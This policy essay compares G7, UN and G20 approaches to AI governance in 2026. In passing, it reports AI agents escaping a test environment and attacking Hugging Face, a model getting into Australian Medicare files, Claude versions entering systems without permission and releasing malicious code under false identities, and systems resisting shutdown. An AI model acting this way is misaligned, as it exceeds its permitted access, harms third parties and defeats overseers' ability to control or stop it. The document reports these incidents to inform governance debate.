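The leaders already had a lunch with AI executives on their programme for 17 June. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came, and so did the heads of smaller companies from the other members: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Kirton says this was only the second time G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with company executives, after a meeting with internet companies in 2011.

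*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis used the lunch to propose a US-led alliance that would set rules for AI. Canada was in favour, but the lunch had no binding result. The two men run companies that the alliance would regulate, and both would benefit if American rules became the common ones. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it gave the other governments a reason for caution in a week when they had just lost two models because of American rules.

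### The trusted partners scheme

The withdrawal led the leaders to discuss a trusted partners scheme, under which countries or companies outside the United States could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* attributed the news to unnamed sources and said the scheme was meant to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. In a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued for access in terms that Washington might accept: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected."

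The idea makes sense for both sides. European banks process American money, so a weakness in their software is partly an American problem, and a model that finds the weakness first helps both. It is harder to decide who qualifies and who can withdraw the status. If the United States alone can withdraw it, an ally with the status is somewhat better off than one without it, but no more secure against a sudden order than it was on 12 June.

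The leaders did not adopt the scheme at Évian. Macron expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models, but Bitter still described the scheme as a "reported initiative" in mid-July. Both models had been available again since 1 July, according to Lawfare, which ended the immediate problem. It isn't clear that the G7 discussions helped restore access. Neither the leaders' text from Évian nor the chair's statement in October, as Akinai describes it, sets up a trusted partners scheme. The allies regained access through another decision made in Washington, and they gained no right to keep it.

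### What the leaders signed at Évian

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, by Macron's count. None was mainly about frontier AI, and the closest was a call for a safer digital space for children. The leaders dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is otherwise about trade, energy and the world economy.

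In that paragraph, the leaders make three requests. They ask finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from artificial intelligence", in coordination with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They ask that the G7's cyber expert group, "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They also "encourage further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". The paragraph sets no deadline, creates no new body and does not address what a developer may build.

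Press accounts made the leaders' commitments sound bigger. techpartner.news reported that the leaders had pledged closer coordination and would task officials with assessing the effects of frontier models on financial stability, but the growth statement requires officials only to discuss these matters. Bitter says the leaders also agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for AI models, but those words do not appear in the statement.

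The paragraph was still of some use. The cyber expert group brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. In October 2025, HM Treasury (2025) had already published the group's advice that governments monitor the cyber risks of AI and work with companies and academics. Finance ministers and governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October 2026. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 planned tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had not announced a date. A small group of allies can run such exercises well because participants have to admit where their own systems are weak.

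### The chair's statement of October 2026

Macron told reporters at Évian that G7 members had agreed to build a "platform for cooperation" among democracies. It would develop common standards for frontier models and share information about their effects on security, and ministers would finish the work in September.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken with his G7 counterparts about establishing an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The more formal follow-up came on 20 October, when digital and technology ministers met online and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation, which Akinai summarises in detail.

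The statement goes further on risk than the ministers' declaration of May. Besides cyberattacks and weapons, it warns of unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The French chair got this subject into a G7 text within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage of their work, including before putting a model on the market. France recorded the need for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them. Australia lacked roughly this kind of approach when OpenAI's model got into its Medicare files.

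On institutions the statement is cautious. It recommends drawing on existing work, including the international testing network, the standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. It also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group to improve coordination within the G7. Four separate groups currently deal with parts of the problem:

| G7 group | Who takes part, or where it belongs |
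|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | The digital ministers' track |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors |
| Ise-Shima cyber group | The foreign ministers' track |

The proposed fifth group could be useful in an emergency. Suppose a new model turns out to be able to break into payment systems and a hostile state gets hold of it. This would concern all four existing groups, but no single official would be responsible for bringing them together. A high-level group could do that within hours if its members had the authority and could contact each other directly.

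Macron had described the platform as agreed in June, but four months later the ministers did not create it. According to Akinai, the statement says only that the members were able to consider several possible measures, including the platform. The statement was not binding, and because France issued it alone, the other members didn't have to endorse even that.

Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the G7 ministers to discuss protecting children online, but only the members and the OECD took part in the session on AI security. Supporters would say that the advantage of a small group is that it can limit who discusses a subject like security. But this limit also excluded South Korea, despite its role in making AI chips.

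### Leading without China

G7 members can warn each other about dangerous models, compare their tests and rehearse a banking crisis without China's help, and they would probably speak more freely with China absent. Its absence matters more for a limit on building dangerous models, because Chinese developers would not be covered by it and people in G7 countries could still download their open-weight models.

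Supporters answer that the G7 can set an example which others adopt, and the Friends Group shows that many countries are willing to associate themselves with the G7's work. Supporters also argue that the group can invite China when it needs to. On 11 June, Macron held a video call with China, the G7 and partner countries about imbalances in the world economy, and said it was the first such exchange in more than twenty years. A G7 chair could arrange a similar call about AI incidents.

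The first answer seems weaker than the second, because friendly governments without frontier developers can't do much to change Chinese practice. A call would at least reach the right people, but China would be a guest at a meeting whose members had already settled their position. By Kirton's account, several of those members see the work partly as a way of beating China. Bitter, who also belongs to the G7 Research Group, admits that excluding China leaves the framework's "claim to universal legitimacy" unresolved.

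### Depending on Washington

The strongest argument for leading through the G7 is that it is home to most frontier developers outside China, but this is mainly because of the United States. The other members each sent the head of a serious AI company to the lunch at Évian, but the Associated Press described these companies as smaller labs. The US government can give orders about the most capable models, while other G7 governments can mostly only make requests. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, writes that US strategic interests are increasingly shaping the rules that the companies called for.

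Supporters can fairly reply that the dependence comes from the industry and would exist in any forum. The United States could have issued the same order if the G7 had never met, and the summit at least let six allied leaders raise it with President Trump in person within days. Kirton's argument about shared interests is also partly persuasive, because American companies lose customers when their government shuts off a product, and American agencies want allied networks to be secure.

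Besides making that argument, the allies are trying to develop their own AI. The European Commission plans large computing centres called AI gigafactories, and Canada announced a plan in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, went to Évian hoping to extend his company's partnerships to every G7 country. Bitter thinks the members intend to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time, but doubts they can do so for long. Pursuing both seems a sensible hedge, because an ally with a usable model of its own has less to lose when it disagrees with Washington. Critics told Reuters, however, that Europe was still years behind.

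### The American chair in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 chair on 1 January 2027. Its government has used the G20 to promote deregulation and has rejected global governance of AI outright. As chair, it could drop the high-level group by never scheduling a discussion of it. France keeps the chair until the end of December, so in early December 2026 it had less than four weeks to secure a decision on the group.

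There are some reasons to think the work would survive. The OECD runs the reporting framework and doesn't need the G7 chair's permission to publish answers. The American government joined the May declaration, which praises that framework. Kirton points out that Trump attended both summits where the G7 made its pioneering AI commitments, in 2018 and 2025, and agreed to all of them. A US chair might also take up the cybersecurity part of the agenda, since the US government wants to protect American systems and keep dangerous capabilities from rivals. It would have much less reason to promote common rules for what American developers may build.

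Other members can continue in smaller groups. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to pursue international norms on AI there, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after a meeting that Macron hosted in November. The plan is sensible for a year when the G7 may not be receptive, but it means a G7 member is preparing to pursue those norms in a forum that includes China.

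## The case for including every country: the G20 to 2025 and the United Nations

The G7 invites guests when it needs them, but guests have no right to block wording in its statements. China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, see this as the basic flaw in letting a small club of countries lead on AI. They want the main rules on AI to come from forums where developing countries are members, which until 2025 meant the G20 as well as the United Nations.

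### Why those at risk want a say

AI can harm people whether or not their country built it. Australia had no part in the OpenAI project that got into its Medicare files, and a virus designed with a model's help would not stay in the country where a company trained the model. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI acting beyond human control is a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). On this view, the governments that host AI developers shouldn't decide alone how much risk everyone else faces.

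Guterres said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). At present, AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

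Legitimacy also affects how well rules work. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it, and a developer that dislikes the G7's rules could put its data centre in a country that never accepted them. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, argued in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (China Daily (2024)). In July 2025, the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa, likewise called for AI governance with "the United Nations at its core".

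Brazil, India and South Africa stress different problems. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, worries most about companies. He told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a few technology firms were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued at the Paris summit that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. South Africa used its year as G20 chair to press for more computing power in Africa.

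Access to AI overlaps with safety. In a Security Council debate in 2025, Somalia and Sierra Leone argued that the uneven spread of AI leaves vulnerable countries at risk, according to the Stimson Center. Australia learned of its own breach from an email, and a state with few security specialists and no advanced models will struggle even more to notice an intrusion by an AI agent, let alone trace it.

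### AI in the G20, 2019 to 2025

The G20 leaders first agreed on AI principles at Osaka in June 2019. The principles were non-binding and came from a recommendation of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. China, India, Indonesia and Russia therefore accepted principles written by an organization they did not belong to. Supporters of the G7 can take this as proof that principles written by a smaller group spread to other countries. Those who favor including every country can reply that the principles reached these four only because the G20, a wider forum, adopted them.

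AI was a minor subject at the next three summits. It returned under its own heading at New Delhi in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the leaders addressed it again in Rio de Janeiro and Johannesburg.

| Leaders' declaration | On safety | On access and development |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka, June 2019 | Principles under which AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk" | AI as a means to the UN's development goals; investment, skills and help for workers |
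| New Delhi, September 2023 | Safety and "appropriate human oversight", in a list of about a dozen matters that "must be addressed" | A "pro-innovation" approach to regulation; AI for the public good and the development goals |
| Rio de Janeiro, November 2024 | Nearly the same list, now under the aim of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI; risks to workers' rights | Digital divides within and between countries; training and support for developing countries |
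| Johannesburg, November 2025 | Much the same list again | An AI for Africa initiative, covering computing power, skills and data |

The safety language barely changed in these years, while the passages on development became longer and more specific. None of the four declarations deals with AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. The New Delhi declaration has one paragraph out of 83 under a heading on AI, and safety is one item in a list in that paragraph.

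The G20's history as an economic forum is a likelier explanation for its limited attention to severe risks than reluctance among developing countries. Its officials were used to negotiating about growth, trade and jobs, whereas developing countries had shown they were willing to discuss severe risks by signing at Bletchley and Seoul. American resistance can't explain the Johannesburg text, because the United States stayed away. The countries that came could have written about frontier risk, but they focused on Africa's access to the technology.

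The leaders in Rio also recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation. China was still arguing for that role in September 2026, after the American chair had turned the G20 towards deregulation. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, asked members at the ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill to support the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards.

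### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's evidence. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed both as "important platforms" in his *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

Guterres recommended 40 experts who had applied to join the panel through an open call. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Tanner and colleagues note that the members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN did not need unanimity to set up the panel, so an American objection was not enough to stop it.

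The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the preliminary report of July 2026 because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. They did say that policymakers may find it too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. The panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. It also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, as Rudaw reported.

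The panel can also publish shorter briefs between its yearly reports. The first subjects it announced were the environment, child safety and how well different policy instruments work. In September, as world leaders gathered in New York, it published a brief on AI agents and the risk that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The brief came out about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, according to the Center on International Cooperation, described the attack in detail. A negotiated UN text on the attack would almost certainly have taken longer and named fewer of the parties involved.

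Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's preliminary report does not establish its independence. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them. At the Security Council in September, he called for governments to license frontier AI. Governments that oppose licensing may hold this against the panel, although the panel has not recommended it.

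### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, alongside companies, scientists and campaign groups. All 193 could attend, but the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, puts the number of countries above 170. On either count, far more countries took part than belong to the G7 or the G20.

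The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary but no agreed declaration, so the summary has about the same standing as a chair's statement. Its main themes were the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. It also records calls for developing countries to gain the means to build and govern AI as well as use it. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, went further in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asking governments to carry out their existing commitments, with funding and progress that others could measure.

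The consultations before the meeting may have been more revealing. They drew over 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. If every government has an equal say at the UN, most will probably push for access rather than a focus on frontier risk, at least until an incident hits them directly. This doesn't refute the argument for including them, because people who bear a risk are entitled to have other priorities, but it does affect what kind of agreement the UN is likely to produce.

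The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve three-year terms. Guterres, who has promoted both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

AI was the main subject of the UN's September gathering before the Security Council took it up. In the General Assembly's debate, 128 speakers raised AI, more than raised climate change or human rights, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). Guterres proposed in his speech a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

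France held the Council's presidency that month and called a meeting on AI and international security. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he cited versions of Anthropic's Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both companies had meant to keep the models off the internet. Barrot added that governments would be naive to think they knew about every incident.

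The Council had discussed AI before, first at a British-led meeting in July 2023 and later at an American-led one in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). But this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

Four outsiders briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, and some also proposed international agreements. Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) had reported that day that the two Chinese developers were expected to speak too,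 but Xinhua's accounts don't list either among those who briefed the Council. If they were absent, ambassadors questioned the American industry about its accidents without hearing from its main competitors.

Governments then set out quite different positions. Shang Xuqian and Tan Jingjing summarise them in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026):

- France urged countries to write common rules within the UN and to develop AI no faster than people can understand and control its risks.
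- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe, that AI companies are transparent and that countries are better prepared for accidents.
- Russia agreed that people must stay in control of AI, but wanted each state to decide on the controls for itself. International talks should involve only governments and proceed by consensus.
- The United States opposed slowing down and rejected international controls.

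Russia supports talks at the UN but, like the United States, wants each country to set its own rules, so the Security Council's permanent members are not simply split between the United States and the other four.

China proposed a global governance framework built on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel and a larger voice for developing countries. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reported that Fu Cong also wanted countries to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and said every country had the right to choose its own AI products. That right is a principle of sovereignty, but asserting it also helps Chinese companies sell AI in countries where the US government would prefer they did not. The report mentions no draft text or timetable.

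None of these accounts mentions a resolution or an agreed statement. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international effort that would take time. Fu made a similar case at another Council debate on 24 November and added that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026)).

Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". He had a point about its powers, because the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. But it is an odd choice for a movement against exclusive groups, since it has only fifteen members and the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a decision. No African country has a permanent seat, which Rahman described as an injustice a few days later.

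### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has also created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among the members. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

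Critics suspect that the organisation is mainly a vehicle for Chinese influence. China proposed it, hosts it and launched it at a conference that also showcases Chinese products. China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, described the organisation as a push to shape the governance of AI outside the UN system, which is in tension with Fu's insistence that the UN should be the main channel. Experts at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that no Western and few African countries had taken part, and called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

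China's government answers that the organisation is open to any country, unlike a club that chooses its members, and that it responds to demand from developing countries. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. His presence helps China's claim that the new body supports the UN, but it doesn't give the UN any authority over that body.

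Both accounts could be true. China gains influence by offering training and technology, and the countries that accept get something they want. American initiatives work in a similar way. It is more useful to ask whether the organisation ever constrains Chinese developers, for example by requiring them to report dangerous incidents to the other members. By early December 2026 the organisation had a treaty, a headquarters and a list of founding members, but no public record of testing a model or setting a safety rule.

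### Can nearly 200 states agree on anything precise?

The obvious objection is that a text acceptable to every government will contain only what none of them objects to, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. The G20, with far fewer members than the UN, repeated the same safety list for three summits. Some of the experts that Tanner and colleagues quote found the discussion in Geneva abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue.

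But smaller groups have written vague texts too. At Évian, seven governments and the EU only asked their finance officials to "further discuss" the risks of AI. When one powerful member does not want a limit, a group of seven is almost as likely to write a vague text as a group of 193. Larger groups take longer to agree and have more possible objectors, but size isn't the only cause of vagueness, and perhaps not the main one.

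The UN can also act without consensus. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel by a vote, and the panel published a specific account of a named company's accident without asking any government to approve the wording. The UN seems to do better when governments agree on a task and hand it to experts than when they negotiate every sentence themselves. This approach works for establishing facts but less well for limiting developers, since a majority of states can't make the United States or China obey a rule it has rejected.

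Older treaties suggest a way round the problem. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began in 1987 with a few dozen signatories and now covers every UN member. It sets precise limits and gave developing countries more time to meet them, and its members later added a fund to help those countries comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has near-universal membership and detailed inspection rules, but a conference of about forty states negotiated it before other countries joined.

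An AI agreement could follow the same order, with a smaller group drafting the limits and the UN opening them to every country. Countries that joined later would want something in return, and most of them have been asking for access to the technology since 2019. A safety agreement may therefore have to include some of the development aims that take up so much of the G20's declarations. No government has yet put a draft of such a bargain before the UN, and the limits would matter only if the two countries with 90 percent of the computing power accepted it.

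## The case against new international bodies: the United States and the G20 in 2026

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power, and the US government rejects any global body that would limit how American companies use that power. Since 2025 the Trump administration has argued that each nation should govern AI under its own laws. The United States chaired the G20 in 2026, which gave the administration a chance to put this view into a text that all the large economies accept.

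### The American argument

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. He said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global structures around it (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also said that the United States was already taking steps to keep progress safe, and that countries should make their own rules for AI (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

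Most of this was familiar. Kratsios had already told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In the 2026 speech, he added a warning about international dialogue itself, which he said "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation). His objection therefore extends to forums that have no power now, such as the UN's Global Dialogue, because they might acquire some. In the week of the 2026 speech, President Trump also called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

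The administration's main complaint is that international bodies would slow a useful technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios said AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). If AI helps to find a drug a year sooner, a rule that delays the AI leads to deaths the drug would have prevented, and those deaths are much harder to see than an accident. A global regulator would probably be slower than a national one to correct such a rule, since many governments would have to agree. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because no country would have a different rule to compare it with.

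The administration also talks a good deal about sovereignty. Its practical worry seems to be that a global regulator of frontier AI would mostly regulate American companies, and that China and Russia would help to run it. The General Assembly's vote on the scientific panel showed how easily other countries can outvote the United States. A treaty wouldn't bind the United States without its consent, and it has a veto in the Security Council. But other countries could adopt a UN standard as a condition for selling AI in their markets, and American companies would then have to meet it. This is probably the most realistic form of the drift that Kratsios fears.

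The last argument is that new bodies would duplicate the work of national agencies, which already supervise banks, aircraft and medicines and know those industries well. In remarks prepared for the G20's technology ministers, Kratsios said that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem" (GDN Online, citing Reuters). He accepted that some technologies need new rules and gave the example of drone delivery, because existing aviation rules were not designed for it on a large scale (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026).

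The drone example also shows a weakness in the argument. An aviation regulator can write the missing rules for drones, but it is much less clear which agency should supervise an AI developer's internal experiments.

### What Washington does instead

Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026), but the executive order he signed at the start of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for frontier developers to give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. That could give officials time to find out, for example, whether a model can hack into power stations, and to warn the operators. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

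In October, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that the result is nevertheless a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. American developers don't formally need permission to launch a model, but they all now know that the government can take a new model off the market within days, and that a competitor limited a release when officials asked. A cautious company would hand over its model early and wait for a favourable response, much as it would if the law required a licence.

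Lawfare seems right about the incentives, though two cases are not many and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly. An informal system may also be less transparent than a formal one. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show and how to appeal. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that, as of early November, officials would not disclose how the framework works. A foreign government that wants to know whether Washington has tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons therefore has to take Washington's word for it.

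In the autumn Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but Congress has not passed a law giving it any powers (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It will presumably have to rely on those that government departments already have.

The older controls on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China also remain. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick indicated in September that he saw no reason to relax them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

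The administration offers partnership to friendly countries. At the June summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the technology supply chain, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg argued that countries should aim for "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than try to build every layer of that chain at home (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). This would spare a small country from having to copy what its partners do well. But he spoke on 25 June, when Anthropic's two models were still offline because of an American order, so his audience had a recent example of how depending on a partner can be risky.

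The US government and its critics agree more than the speeches suggest. Both think a government should be able to examine a frontier model before the public can use it, but they disagree about which governments should have a say in what happens after the examination.

### A narrower G20

The American chair had already cut the G20 to four working groups and three themes when the leaders' envoys met to negotiate in Washington at the end of June. Two delegates told Patrick that the United States wanted to delete language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the draft leaders' declaration and concentrate instead on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and what it calls fair trade. Both delegates were anonymous, and one was openly critical of the Americans, but their account fits the priorities the State Department had published.

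AI was not on the delegates' list. The G20's main work on it took place at the Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September, which the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office hosted. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk joined by video. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House official who said beforehand that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan considers this procedural approach effective because the United States would not have to argue against any particular safety rule if there were no institution to write one.

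### What the ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The ministers adopted three texts. The main statement has six "pillars": regulation, public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026) set out nine aims for training workers and students. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) lists 24 aims that cover a technology from research through testing to widespread use.

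Press reports described the Carolina Principles as an accord on AI regulation, but the text does not mention AI and refers throughout to "emerging technologies". Kratsios presented this as a strength, because governments could apply the principles to any new technology under any legal system. It also means that the ministers could endorse them without discussing how frontier AI differs from other technologies, such as drones.

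The word "risk" appears four times in the principles, always in general terms. For instance, standards should reflect "a balance of risk considerations and opportunities" where appropriate. The word "safety" does not appear in the principles, and the main G20 statement uses it only once, in a passage about using AI to compare product data between trading partners. None of the three texts covers weapons, agents that act outside their instructions, or loss of control. The ministers do not ask developers to do anything before releasing a model, and they do not provide for reporting accidents.

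These omissions are striking because the ministers met only weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two passages sit especially badly with that attack:

- In the principles, the ministers support faster approval for pilot projects in supervised environments, on the grounds that such environments "carry lower risk". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment that was supposed to isolate the agents.
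- In the statement, they affirm that consumers will decide through competition which AI models best meet their needs. Competition can show which model writes the best software, but it does little for a company that another firm's agents attack.

Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm," not hypothetical harm. Loss of control was no longer purely hypothetical by then, so even his test would seem to allow some rules on it.

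The United States did not get everything it had asked for. The adopted text has no clause calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star reported that it did. The ministers "call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", but they also allow for engagement in international discussions, which leaves room for the UN Dialogue. The wording on regulation also seems to have softened. According to GDN Online, Kratsios's prepared remarks described countries as agreeing to "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, whereas the adopted principle is to "focus" it on them, which still allows governments to legislate on other matters.

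### Why so many governments could accept it

Lutnick told reporters that every member had agreed, although South Africa, which Washington had refused to invite, presumably took no part. He praised the other members for not staying outside the consensus "just so they can make a point" (IANS). They had little reason to stay out, because the principles are voluntary and governments that want strict rules can use most of them as easily as governments that want few.

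| What the Carolina Principles recommend | How a government that wants few rules could use it | How a government that wants strict rules could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing legal frameworks where possible | Pass no special law on AI | Keep the AI law it already has |
| Focus new regulation on novel considerations | Legislate rarely | Treat loss of control as novel and legislate on it |
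| Update rules when evidence shows they no longer fit | Repeal rules that get in the way | Tighten rules after an accident |
| Consider the cost of delayed adoption, "among other factors" | Approve products sooner | Weigh the cost of accidents as well |

China could sign without giving anything up. The references to sovereignty and domestic technology suit a government that objects to American control of AI, and the lack of safety thresholds may have suited it too. The Star reported that same week that an account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster had accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. China had also accepted only part of the G20 finance ministers' statement, so it was willing to object when a text affected its interests.

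The European members could sign because the text does not challenge the EU's AI Act. The ministers refer to "risk-based approaches" and national legal frameworks, and the Act is a legal framework based on levels of risk. The EU also had reasons to avoid another dispute, since the United States was using tariffs and other measures to press it to relax its digital rules. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said afterwards that it is "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

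Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety (Stan). The agreed texts refer to trust but contain little on safety. The ministers used the word "trustworthy" nine times in their statement without defining it, and the principles mention building public trust as a way to encourage adoption.

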